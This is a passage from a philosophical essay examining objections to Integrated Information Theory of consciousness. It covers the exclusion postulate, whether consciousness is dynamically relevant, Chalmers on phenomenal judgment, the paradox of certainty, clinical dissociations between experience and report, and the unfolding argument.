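The second step depends on exclusion, the rule that overlapping systems cannot all be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, argues that this rule makes a person's consciousness depend on facts that may make no difference to anything she does. Besides the case of the tiny organism in the brain, he describes an election with so many voters and ballot questions that it integrates more information than any voter's brain. The voters would then lose consciousness, and a single extra vote could be enough to cause this, since the election either integrates more information than their brains or doesn't.

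Schwitzgebel thinks this abandons the appealing principle that beings broadly similar in behaviour, self-reports, sophistication and evolutionary history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious. He also finds Tononi's defence of exclusion weak, because Tononi argued that it would be absurd for a third consciousness to arise when two people talk, but was already willing to grant a little consciousness to a photodiode.

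The election is a poor example under the current version of the measure. Voters send in their ballots, but the count sends nothing back to them while it is under way, and a one-way network has a φs of zero. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post argued similarly that the organism would probably interact too weakly with the brain to form a larger whole with it. An outside system could exclude the brain only if signals ran strongly in both directions between them.

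Those signals could still be exactly the ones the brain would have received anyway. In the loop, for example, A drops out of the complex once B replays on more than about 45% of steps, but A follows the same rule throughout, and the lamp connected to it never misses a flash.

On the question of causes, cases like Schwitzgebel's are worse for IIT than neuron replacement. After a replacement, proponents can say that a different mechanism has taken over. In Schwitzgebel's kind of case, the same neurons produce the same words in the same way, and the only change is in which complex they belong to. The reasoning of *Only what exists can cause* implies that the woman caused her words before the change and the larger system causes them afterwards. Proponents can consistently say this, since IIT counts how units would respond in states that never occur. But the true cause can then change from one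 thing to another without affecting what happens next.

### Whether experience must change the physics

Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, consider a more demanding kind of influence. They call consciousness dynamically relevant if a conscious system develops differently from how a physical theory alone predicts. Their simplest illustration is a theory of a car's motion that includes the steering wheel and pedals but ignores the load. A heavy box in the back is dynamically relevant for this theory because it changes the car's path, while the colour of the seats has no effect on the path.

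Let M be a theory of consciousness and P the physical theory beneath it. Consciousness is dynamically relevant according to M if

$$S\text{ is conscious}\;\Rightarrow\;k_M|_P\neq k_P$$

Here k_P is the sequence of states that P predicts for a system S, and k_M|_P is the sequence that M predicts, described in P's terms.

Kleiner and Ludwig prove that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious. The idea behind the proof rests on three assumptions:

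- Manufacturers design and test processors so that nothing can alter the computations they are supposed to perform.
- If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, something alters its computations.
- AI systems run on such processors.

The second assumption looks doubtful, because consciousness might affect the electrons in a chip without affecting its computations. The full proof handles this case by assuming that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on facts at the computational level or above. If consciousness affected a chip's electrons but not its computations, a chip that followed physics alone would perform the same computations and so would also be conscious. But dynamical relevance implies that no conscious system follows physics alone. IIT's proponents would welcome the conclusion that conventional processors are not conscious, but they cannot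 use this proof because they deny that consciousness depends only on facts at the computational level or above.

Kleiner and Ludwig find a mismatch between IIT's metaphysics and its mathematics. If experience is what fundamentally exists, it should affect physical events. But the calculation takes a physical description of a system and produces a description of the system's experience, without changing the physical events. Kleiner and Ludwig think IIT's proponents should revise the mathematics to make consciousness dynamically relevant.

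Such a revision could undermine the replacement argument. If experience made neurons behave differently from what known physics predicts, chips that followed only the known physical rules would leave out its influence, and the patient might begin to behave strangely. The surgeon could instead measure how each neuron behaves in a conscious brain and build chips that do the same. The argument would then apply again, unless no rule for individual neurons could capture the influence of experience.

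IIT's proponents have little reason to make this change. To support dynamical relevance, Kleiner and Ludwig describe an experiment in which a subject presses a button if she consciously sees a briefly shown image. The button press is evidence about her experience only if it depends on her experience, but this dependence does not require any departure from physics. A theory of mechanics that included the box would predict the loaded car's path exactly. Likewise, if an experience is the causal structure of some neurons, a complete physical description of the brain already includes whatever the experience does.

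Kleiner and Ludwig try to exclude this possibility with a lemma that if consciousness is dynamically relevant for a theory at one level, it is also relevant for every theory beneath it, down to quantum mechanics. Their proof requires the lower theory's predictions, translated into the higher theory's terms, to agree with the higher theory's own predictions, and they do not assume this in general. Their own example of a car is a counterexample, since a loaded car deviates from the simple theory's prediction while still obeying mechanics. Experience can therefore affect what people say even if conscious brains obey the laws of physics exactly.

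### Why the words match the experience

Even if experience helps produce speech, IIT's proponents still have to explain why the speech is accurate. They can do this fairly well for some ordinary descriptions. Suppose a woman looks at a street and says the church is to the left of the bank. According to IIT, the scene feels spatial to her because of grids of neurons at the back of her cortex. The activity of those grids presumably also guides her words, which would explain why her words match her experience.

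This fits what Chalmers calls realizationism, the view that consciousness carries out the processes behind our reports, even if something else could have done so. He compares this to beliefs about tables. A neuroscientist could explain such a belief without mentioning tables, and the same brain processes could occur with no table present, but the belief is well grounded as long as a table in fact caused it.

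Chalmers considers realizationism the most promising approach, but he worries that it makes the truth of our reports a matter of luck. If the processes that produce these reports could run without experience, it seems lucky that in us they run with it. The luck would disappear if only experience could play the necessary causal roles. Chalmers finds this idea in a strong version of the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's view that experiences are by nature causal powers. IIT also identifies experience with causal power, but its proponents allow that a computer with almost no experience could produce the same reports, so they cannot remove the luck in this way.

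The explanation is weakest for the statements that matter most to the theory. People say that their experience is a single whole, and according to IIT this is true because their complex is integrated. Nobody has shown that integration leads them to say it. People might describe their experience as unified because their brain's speech areas use a simplified model of the rest of the brain's activity, and a much less integrated system could use an equally simple model.

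Researchers could investigate this by building systems that describe their own states. Chalmers mentions a small program by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris that uses automated reasoning to produce statements resembling, in some respects, what people say about consciousness. He notes that most people would deny that such a simple program is conscious. If more sophisticated programs of this kind reproduced people's puzzlement in detail, and did so because of how they modelled themselves, integration would add very little to the explanation of why we say we are conscious.

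## Whether the theory undermines the certainty it starts from

Moon and Pae also object that if a patient can lose her experience and still believe that she has it, then the rest of us, whose brains are unaltered, can't be certain that we are conscious either. This is especially awkward for IIT because its proponents start from the existence of experience and infer everything else from it. They write on the *axioms and postulates* page of their online guide that one's own experience "requires no proof". *IIT Wiki Version 1.0* (Hendren and colleagues, 2024) lists six steps in the theory's method, starting with introspection and ending with extrapolation beyond humans. Moon and Pae are in effect arguing that the proponents' conclusions about machines, reached at the last step, discredit the introspection they relied on at the first.

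### The paradox of certainty

Moon and Pae call their argument the paradox of certainty. It can be set out like this:

1. IIT starts from each person's certainty that their own experience exists.
2. If IIT is true, a rational and attentive system can be completely wrong about its own experience.
3. So if IIT is true, being convinced that one is conscious does not guarantee that one is.
4. So if IIT is true, nobody can be certain that their own experience exists.
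5. So if IIT is true, there is no reason to believe it.

They compare this to Descartes's demon, which could make us believe in an external world that did not exist. Something might likewise make us believe in experiences we do not have.

IIT's proponents accept the first two claims, at least for a patient who runs entirely on a conventional computer, and the third follows from them. The argument depends mostly on the step from the third claim to the fourth. Twin Tononi, Shanahan's simulated patient, is as convinced as the real Tononi that he is conscious, so conviction doesn't guarantee consciousness. The real Tononi therefore can't be certain that he is conscious if conviction is all he has to go on, but he may be certain if he has further evidence that his twin lacks.

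The last step also doesn't follow, because a theory can start from something less than certain. Someone who was 99.9% sure of being conscious would still have good reason to look for a theory of consciousness, though they could no longer call their starting point irrefutable.

Moon and Pae also conflate two kinds of mistake. Their patient Mary is wrong about the red of a tomato, but she still hears, thinks and feels, so she is right that she has some experience. Only a patient who has lost all experience could be wrong about that. The Twin Tononi case therefore challenges IIT's zeroth axiom, that experience exists, while the cases of Mary and Joe challenge the other five, which describe what every experience is like. If Joe can attend closely to a colour and be wrong about how it looks to him, someone else might attend closely to her visual field and be wrong about whether it forms a single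 whole.

### Chalmers and his zombie twin

Chalmers faced a similar problem long before Moon and Pae. In *The Conscious Mind*, he argues that it is logically possible for him to have a zombie twin who is physically identical to him but has no experience. The twin would write the same book about the mystery of consciousness. Writing a book is behaviour, so it should have a physical explanation, and the same explanation would cover both authors. Experience then seems irrelevant to explaining why anyone claims to have it. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment.

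The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that views like this one make it impossible to know about one's own experience. The zombie uses the same mechanisms as Chalmers to judge that it is conscious, but its judgment is unjustified. If mechanisms are what justify a judgment, Chalmers's own is unjustified too. Chalmers accepts that in that case the starting point of his position "would be destroyed", and Moon and Pae say the same about IIT.

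One reply is that introspection is reliable in us and unreliable in zombies. Philosophers say something similar about a brain in a vat, which a computer feeds with false signals about tables and chairs. Such a brain knows nothing about its surroundings, but the mere possibility of one does not make ordinary eyesight unreliable. IIT's proponents can likewise say that the possibility of patients with silicon neurons being wrong about their own experience does not make our introspection unreliable. Their argument that evolution made human reports trustworthy is a reply of this kind.

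Chalmers thinks this reply is too weak to give certainty, because someone who depends on a reliable connection can't rule out that it has failed in her own case. The weakness would become obvious if simulated people, who experience nothing according to the theory, were common. Suppose a woman's only evidence that she is conscious is something simulated people also have. If there is one simulated person for every million people with ordinary brains, she should think there is about a one-in-a-million chance that she experiences nothing. If there are three simulated people for every ordinary person, she should be 75% confident that she experiences nothing, which nobody with a headache would accept.

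### Acquaintance with experience

Chalmers answers that having an experience is itself evidence for believing that one has it. He calls our relation to our experiences "acquaintance" and says it is more basic than belief. When he sees red, the red experience justifies his belief that he is having one. The zombie says the same words but lacks this evidence. Critics object that Chalmers would have formed the belief even without the experience. He replies that evidence can justify a belief even if the person could have held the belief without it.

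He also denies that we could be wrong about having experience in the way a brain in a vat is wrong about its surroundings. Philosophers who describe such brains give them experiences just like ours. Things couldn't seem the same to us if we had no experience, because experience is part of how things seem.

IIT's proponents can adopt this answer, and they already describe knowledge of one's own experience as direct acquaintance. They imagine that scientists have agreed on a way to measure consciousness, and that their machine gives a reading of zero for a woman who is wide awake. They say she should not trust the reading. Twin Tononi would also reject a reading of zero, and if IIT is true, he would be mistaken. But that doesn't make the advice bad for her, because no conscious person who follows it will be mistaken.

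Proponents also defend the zeroth axiom by arguing that doubting one's experience is itself an experience. This adds less than it seems to, because Twin Tononi could go through the same reasoning, and his doubting would not be an experience. The argument works only for someone whose doubts are conscious, and that person is already acquainted with her experience.

Bayne (2001), in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, argues that acquaintance can't deliver certainty either, because distracted people misjudge experiences they are acquainted with. Certainty therefore also requires things like attention, and nobody can be certain of meeting all the requirements. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, replies that being certain of something does not require being certain of what makes that certainty possible. For example, a woman in pain can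 be certain that she feels pain even if she can't rule out that she is too confused to be certain of anything.

IIT's proponents face a different difficulty if they appeal to acquaintance. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, describes a strong version of the view, on which having an experience automatically gives a person infallible knowledge of what it is like. If that were right, Joe would know that the uniforms looked pale to him even while he sincerely judged that they looked bright. His situation would be close to that of Searle's silent patient, a case Chalmers had good reason to reject.

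Chalmers's version is weaker, since he says only that experience provides evidence, which a person may fail to use. Joe would then have conclusive evidence that the uniforms look pale to him, yet ignore it despite being rational and attentive. The closer people's contact with their own experience, the harder it is to believe in someone like Joe. So if IIT's proponents use acquaintance to protect their starting point, they also strengthen the fading qualia argument against IIT.

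### Beliefs that contain the experience

In the 2003 article, Chalmers calls his earlier discussion "at best suboptimal" and adds a second reply. He uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees something red, she attends to the colour and thinks that seeing red is like *this*. Chalmers argues that the red experience is part of her thought, so a physical twin who had a green experience instead would be thinking something different. A zombie twin would have no experience to form that part of the thought, and her thought would be false or empty.

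If an experience is part of the belief about it, the conscious scientist and her zombie twin have different beliefs, so they don't share one that is justified in one of them and unjustified in the other. Shoemaker's argument assumed that they have the same belief. It also no longer matters whether the experience causes the belief, since being part of a belief is a closer connection than causing it.

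Yetter-Chappell (2016) makes a related point in *There Is No Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment*, arguing that the paradox appears only when people combine a non-physical view of experience with a physical view of the subject who has it and of how that subject thinks. Moon and Pae combine views in a similar way. They take their account of experience from IIT, but they treat noticing and believing as information processing, which a computer can do as well as a brain. IIT's proponents need not accept this. Albantakis and Tononi, who think complex behaviour is meaningless unless a conscious being performs it, would probably deny that Twin Tononi believes anything.

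This reply protects fewer beliefs than IIT's proponents need. Chalmers argues that a thought of the form "this experience is like *this*" can't be false, because the experience itself supplies the content. He does not extend this to most of what people believe about their experience:

- **Applying an old concept.** Someone who expects a burn may briefly take a cold sensation for a hot one.
- **Comparing two experiences.** Someone can attend to two different colours in her visual field and wrongly judge them to be the same.
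- **Denying an experience.** Someone can be wrong in believing that she is *not* having a certain experience.

Joe could therefore be infallibly right that his experience is like *this* and still be wrong when he calls it bright red or says that two shades look different to him.

IIT's zeroth axiom does fairly well by this standard. Chalmers thinks the step from "this experience is like *this*" to "I am conscious" is short, though it relies on some assumptions about the self. The other five axioms do worse. Exclusion, for example, relies on beliefs about what one does not experience, such as the belief that one does not see the wall behind one's head, and Chalmers thinks such beliefs can be mistaken. All five are also claims about every conceivable experience, which no one could establish by attending to a single experience. So Chalmers's account supports certainty that experience exists,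 but it gives no reason to call the other five axioms irrefutable.

### Twins that someone could build

IIT's problem is harder than Chalmers's because its deluded twins could actually exist. Chalmers's zombies are logically possible, but he thinks the laws of nature rule them out. Replacing Tononi's neurons with a computer would break no law of nature, and if IIT is true, it would leave him with almost no experience.

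Chalmers can therefore say that rational and attentive people are never hugely wrong about their experience in the actual world. IIT's proponents have to add that this accuracy depends on people's hardware, which they can't check by introspection. A woman who wakes up in pain after an operation that nobody has explained to her can be certain that she has some experience. But if IIT is true, she can't tell by introspection whether she has lost some of the experience she had before.

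IIT's twins are less troubling than zombies in one respect, because a scan could distinguish Tononi from his twin but not Chalmers from a zombie. People also have excellent ordinary evidence that nobody has moved their brains into a computer, so they have good reason not to worry about being such a patient. But this evidence can't be the source of the certainty that IIT starts from, because the theory's proponents hold that people infer the existence of brains and scanners from their experience.

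### Whether our own experience is changing unnoticed

Chalmers suggests that ordinary molecular changes in the brain might already be making our qualia dance, so the worry can arise without surgery. Evolution has presumably kept the brain's functions stable through these changes, but there was no selection pressure to keep anything else stable. People dismiss this idea because they assume they would notice any large change in their experience, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption. Chalmers thinks the only principled line between changes that matter and changes that don't is at the level of function.

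IIT's proponents can instead draw the line at the grain with the highest φs. If that grain is the whole neuron, replacing some of a neuron's molecules has no effect on experience as long as its connections and response probabilities stay the same. This answer is principled and deals with the molecular changes that Chalmers describes.

It does not deal with changes in which grain or set of units has the highest score. Moon and Pae, writing about an earlier version of IIT, imagine that a large part of the brain and a few neurons in the visual cortex have exactly the same score, and object that the theory doesn't determine which is conscious. Exact ties should be rare in something as noisy as a brain, but a near-tie would also be a problem, because a slight fluctuation could change which set scores highest.

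In the loop of units A and B, for example, A drops out of the complex once B replays its old states on more than about 45% of steps. If that share drifted back and forth between 44% and 46%, A would repeatedly leave and rejoin the complex, while both units went through the same states as before. Whether anything similar happens in people depends on how far the brain's main complex scores above its rivals. Nobody can calculate that margin, so IIT's proponents can't yet rule out that parts of our experience come and go without our noticing.

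### The missing account of self-knowledge

Moon and Pae trace these problems to a gap in the theory. IIT's proponents explain in detail how a physical system could have an experience, but not how it could know about that experience. A grid of logic gates, for example, could be conscious according to IIT but have no way of knowing it. Shanahan likewise objects that the theory can't explain the self-knowledge it takes as an axiom.

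Moon and Pae are right about the gap, but their remedy goes too far. They count only accessible experiences because, they say, any other kind would be "a conscious experience we cannot be conscious of". This sounds contradictory only because "conscious" has two meanings here. A person can have an experience without forming a belief about it, since the belief also requires attention and concepts. It is not absurd to allow, as Chalmers does, that some fleeting or background experiences may be impossible to attend to in the right way.

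IIT's proponents could try to fill the gap with Chalmers's idea that some beliefs contain the experiences they are about. They would have to show that, in a cause-effect structure, the part corresponding to a thought about red can include the part corresponding to the experience of red. They could begin with a toy network in which some units respond to the states of others. A successful account would distinguish a judgment that contains an experience from one, possibly like Joe's, that depends only on signals from the region where the experience used to be.

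The paradox of certainty shows that IIT lacks an account of self-knowledge, but not that the theory is inconsistent. Someone can be certain that she is conscious and also believe that a machine could falsely claim to be. Until IIT's proponents supply that account, they have to accept that introspection about the character of experience is fallible. This is a real problem for them, because they derive the physical requirements for consciousness from five axioms about that character. Their conclusion that a simulated brain would experience next to nothing depends on those requirements, so it can't be as certain as "I am conscious".

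## Clinical cases in which experience and report come apart

IIT implies that a patient whose neurons are replaced with silicon goes on describing colours and headaches after her experience has gone. This might seem less strange because doctors already know of people whose reports do not match their experience. A precedent for her would be someone who reports experiences that they do not have, but most of the good clinical evidence is about people who have experiences that they cannot report.

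### Following commands without moving

Some people with severe brain injuries do nothing when a doctor asks them to move, but their brain activity shows that they are following the instruction. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for such people among 353 adults at six centres. Staff examined each patient at the bedside using a standard behavioural scale. They also gave instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" while recording brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, or electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp.

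Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them in the recordings. These 60 included 28 of the 140 patients (20%) whom staff had classed as unconscious based on their behaviour. The other 32 had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

The true proportion is hard to estimate. The patients were not a random sample, and the rate ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The recordings also miss many people, since they detected a response in only 43 of the 112 patients (38%) who visibly followed commands at the bedside. If they missed the same share of those who could follow commands but did not move, about 156 of the 241 could follow commands, but that share is unknown.

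Bodien and colleagues point out that these tasks require a patient to understand language, and probably also to remember the instruction and attend to it for minutes. It is natural to conclude that a patient who can do them is conscious. But she can still judge her experience. She has lost only the ability to express it by moving, and the scanner gives her another way to answer. Chalmers would also expect her to be conscious.

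### Under anaesthesia and asleep

Anaesthetists often paralyse a patient's muscles as well as trying to make her unconscious, so a patient who woke during surgery might be unable to show it. In the isolated forearm technique, a pressure cuff keeps the paralysing drug out of one forearm, so that a patient who is awake can move that hand when asked. Tunstall introduced the technique in the 1970s, according to *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*.

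The share of patients who respond varies a lot between studies. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), 12 of 260 patients (4.6%) responded after doctors inserted a breathing tube, and five of them signalled that they were in pain. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, 37 of 338 patients (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) pooled the earlier research, and *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* gives the totals from 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point.

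None of the young adults remembered the commands afterwards, according to the University of Sydney (2022), though one person clearly recalled the surgery. A patient who later says she felt nothing may therefore be wrong. But her mistake would be about the past, and a drug that affects memory could explain it, whereas the patient whose neurons are replaced is wrong about what she is experiencing as she speaks.

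It is also unclear whether a squeeze of the hand shows experience. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* notes that patients in these studies consistently do not move of their own accord to alert anyone. Among the young adults, 13 responded to a command but not to a nonsense sentence, and four did the reverse. Some of these movements may be responses without experience, but they are very simple and come from heavily drugged people, whose state is very different from that of someone discussing a basketball game.

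Dreams are a clearer case because people can describe them on waking. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* includes interviews with volunteers who had just been unresponsive under one of several drugs. Four of 11 people reported dream-like experiences after propofol, five of 11 after sevoflurane, and 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine. Reports after ordinary sleep also vary. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep, which is all sleep other than the rapid-eye-movement (REM) stage known for vivid dreams. Depending on the study, people described a dream after 12% to 45% of awakenings and reported no experience at all after 22% to 50%.

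Marshall and colleagues cite the vivid dreams of REM sleep as a challenge to "purely functionalist accounts", since experience continues without sensory input or visible behaviour. Dreams are a problem for anyone who defines consciousness by inputs and outputs, but not for Chalmers, because a dreaming brain still has a rich internal organization.

### The perturbational complexity index

Some patients can't respond even in a scanner, so researchers have developed a measure that requires no cooperation. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how complex the brain's response is to a magnetic pulse. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, calculated it as follows:

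1. A coil held against the head delivered magnetic pulses to an undamaged part of the cortex, roughly one every two seconds, while 60 electrodes recorded the EEG.
2. A statistical test identified which parts of the cortex were responding to the pulse at each moment between 8 and 300 milliseconds after it. The result was a grid of ones and zeros, covering places and times.
3. A compression algorithm measured how much irregular detail the grid contained, and the researchers adjusted this for the overall balance of ones and zeros.
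4. They repeated the procedure at other sites where possible and kept the patient's highest score.

The PCI score is low if the response stays in one place or spreads everywhere in the same simple pattern. It is high only if different areas affect one another and respond in different ways. IIT's proponents therefore regard PCI as a rough guide to integrated information, though it does not calculate Φ.

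The cutoff of 0.31 perfectly separated conscious from unconscious states in an earlier group of healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate. The conscious states included wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, and the unconscious ones included non-REM sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. In a 2016 study, researchers applied the same cutoff to patients with severe brain injuries. Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated that study with 24 new patients in Moscow.

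| Bedside diagnosis | Above the cutoff in 2016 | Above the cutoff in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious (some purposeful behaviour) | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Unresponsive (reflexes only) | 9 of 43 (21%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

PCI therefore detects almost all the patients who show some sign of consciousness. The 13 unresponsive patients with high scores are harder to interpret. They might be conscious, or they might only have brains that could support consciousness. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four such patients. One had begun to show signs of awareness and the other two had not improved, but three patients are too few to settle the question.

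The method is also hard to use outside research hospitals. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes a faster version that needs fewer electrodes and has a sensitivity of 91.9%.

These patients lend some support to IIT's view that experience does not require behaviour, but they do not show that behaviour can continue without experience. PCI's calibration also depends on reports, since researchers could know that sleepers had been dreaming only if the sleepers said so when they woke.

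### Hemispheres cut off from the body

A more extreme possibility is experience that nobody could ever report. In an operation called hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting a large part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. The patient still lives and talks using the connected hemisphere, but the isolated one can no longer control the body or receive signals from the senses, except sometimes from the nose.

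Colombo and colleagues analysed EEG recordings of ten awake children, made before the operation and between about seven months and three years after it. The operation isolated a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back and side of the brain in the other three. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced prominent slow waves. Its balance of slow and fast activity was typical of deep non-REM sleep, while the other side of the brain showed a waking pattern.

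Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. They are right to be cautious, because people sometimes report dreams after deep sleep, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves.

Brain scans give a different impression. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and analysed eight isolated hemispheres with little damage to the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. Activity in these regions still rose and fell together, as it does in healthy people. But the usual tendency for activity in this network and in other areas to move in opposite directions was much weaker, which Bauer and colleagues think would suggest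 a reduced level of consciousness, if there is any.

Bauer and colleagues consider activity in this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can also persist in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma, so the EEG evidence seems more informative. Both groups suggest probing the isolated tissue with magnetic pulses, and Bauer and colleagues propose measuring PCI.

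Even a high score would show experience without report. The child would be right about her own experience, and a second subject in her head would be unable to speak.

### Blind people who say they can see

Tononi and Koch, proponents of IIT, mention one possible example of report without experience, a sleepwalker who talks. They use her only to show that behaviour can mislead. She would be a poor precedent for a replaced brain, because a sleepwalker cannot hold a normal conversation. She may also experience more than she seems to, since Colombo and colleagues mention recordings from inside the skull showing that parts of the brain can be active as in waking life during disorders of non-REM sleep, which include sleepwalking.

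Anton's syndrome, which Marshall and colleagues do not mention, is a much closer match. People with this condition are blind because of damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but they insist that they can see. They walk into furniture, describe things that are not there, and blame their mistakes on poor light or the wrong glasses. Doctors call this confabulation, which means making false statements without intending to deceive. People with severe memory loss also confabulate, but usually about the past. They might describe a busy morning at the office after spending it in a hospital bed.

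A patient with Anton's syndrome is blind, yet sincerely says that she sees the room. Someone with chips that produce no experience in place of her visual cortex would say the same. But we can't be sure that the patient has no visual experience. She might have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight, in which case she is having a visual experience but is wrong about its cause. Chalmers says only that such patients "likely" have no visual experiences.

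Chalmers's main reply is that these patients are not fully rational. He writes that "anything goes" when someone's belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, and the person might believe they are Napoleon or the moon is pink. Joe, the patient in his thought experiment who has had half his neurons replaced, has no such impairment. He draws sensible conclusions from what he believes, has no psychiatric disorder that biases his reasoning, and does not confabulate the way people with blindness denial do.

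This reply is reasonable but a little hasty. The damage in Anton's syndrome can be narrow, and a patient may talk sensibly about other subjects. Her denial of blindness seems irrational mainly because she ignores obvious evidence, such as her failure to count a doctor's fingers. Joe never receives such evidence, because he counts the fingers correctly. He could therefore be wrong about his experience without showing the irrationality that makes us distrust her.

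But Anton's syndrome seems to require two faults. Many people who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex know that they are blind, so a patient who doesn't know must have a second fault. Both faults affect how she functions, since she can't use her eyes to get around and doesn't learn from her failures. Joe has neither fault. The syndrome is also a poor illustration of Schwitzgebel's explanation of Joe's mistake, in which a healthy introspection module receives the same signals as before. In Anton's syndrome, the visual signals have changed drastically and the patient doesn't register the change.

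### Blindsight and split brains

Blindsight is a mixed case, because patients keep some visual ability but their reports change. It follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes. Patients say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field. But if an experimenter persuades them to guess, some can correctly point to a light there or say which way it is moving far more often than chance would predict. They may insist they are only guessing, and some also report a vague feeling that something happened.

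If these patients are right, they can respond to things that they do not consciously see. This supports IIT's proponents when they say that a clever response does not prove experience. But it also suggests that reports are fairly trustworthy, since the patients stop saying that they see when their visual experience goes. If the replaced patient were like them, she would say that she saw nothing but would guess that the uniforms were red. (Some researchers suspect that people with blindsight have faint visual experiences and are too cautious to call them seeing. They would then be another example of experience without report.)

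Split-brain patients give conflicting reports. To stop their seizures from spreading, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two hemispheres. Colombo and colleagues note that each hemisphere keeps its connections with the body and the outside world, unlike the tissue isolated by hemispherotomy. If an experimenter briefly shows the word "key" to the left of where the patient is looking, only the right hemisphere receives it. The patient says she saw nothing, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, but her left hand can pick out a key by touch.

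Whether her statement is wrong depends on how many subjects of experience there are. If each hemisphere has its own experience, her speech may accurately report one and her hand the other. If she has a single experience that includes the word, she is denying something she sees. In either case, she does not claim an experience she lacks.

Split-brain patients also confabulate. If only the right hemisphere sees an instruction to walk, the patient may get up and then say that she wanted a drink. She sincerely gives the wrong reason for what she did, but she could make this mistake about the cause of her action while being right about everything she was seeing and feeling.

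### Whether separate mechanisms are enough

An IIT proponent might reply that none of these patients has to match Joe exactly, because together the cases suggest that the brain produces reports through mechanisms at least partly separate from those that support experience. If either set of mechanisms can fail without the other, we should not be so surprised if an operation removed experience and left reports intact.

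This reply works against anyone who thinks a sincere report guarantees the experience it describes. If people with Anton's syndrome really have no visual experience, they sincerely claim to see while seeing nothing, so it is not enough to object to IIT by saying that nobody could do this.

The reply establishes little more than that. In each case, doctors can find a change in function that helps explain the mismatch. The patients in Bodien and colleagues' study do not move on request, the surgical patients have taken powerful drugs, and people with Anton's syndrome have lost both their sight and the ability to recognize the loss. Joe's experience would have to fade while all his functions, including memory, attention and judgment, stayed the same, and these cases do not show that this is possible.

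There is no well-documented case of a person making a sincere, rational and general error about their present experience. People with Anton's syndrome are sincere, but their error mainly concerns sight and their judgment about it is impaired. Healthy people make smaller mistakes that are sincere and rational. For example, many of us assume we see the whole scene in front of us in sharp detail, until someone holds a playing card at the edge of our vision and asks us to name it. We can correct this mistake by paying attention, whereas Joe can't correct his.

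However, the lack of a precedent is only weak evidence against IIT. Doctors discover these conditions through abnormal behaviour or brain activity. Someone who functioned perfectly but had lost most of her experience would have no symptoms and report no loss, so we should not expect doctors to have found such a person even if one could exist.

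## Whether the theory can be tested if reports can outlast experience

If IIT is right that a patient can lose her experience and keep reporting it, no experiment that relies on her reports can reveal the loss. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) conclude from similar cases that IIT is either false or outside science.

Their target is any theory on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact. Besides IIT, this includes recurrent processing theory, Victor Lamme's view that visual experience requires signals to travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. The argument goes as follows:

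1. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects report, or on other measurements that scientists have checked against reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two networks apart without looking inside them.
4. Looking inside doesn't settle which one is conscious, because scientists are still trying to find out which internal processes go with consciousness.
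5. If IIT's proponents accept that the feed-forward network could be conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment can test the denial.

### Unfolding a small loop

Adding a button to the loop in which A and B copy each other shows how step 2 works. When someone presses the button, B takes the opposite of A's previous state instead of copying it. A starts on, B starts off, and a lamp shows A's state after three steps.

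| Steps completed | A, B if nobody presses the button | A, B if someone presses it at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on, off | on, off |
| 1 | off, on | off, on |
| 2 | on, off | on, on |
| 3 | off, on | on, on |

To unfold the loop, an engineer builds a new pair of units for each step. A₀ and B₀ hold the starting states. A₁ copies B₀, and B₁ copies A₀, or reverses it if someone presses the button. The next two pairs follow the same rules, and the lamp shows the state of A₃. Signals travel only from one pair to the next, but the lamp's output is the same as before for all eight patterns of button presses. Under the 2023 formulas, φs is 2 ibits for the loop and zero for the unfolded network.

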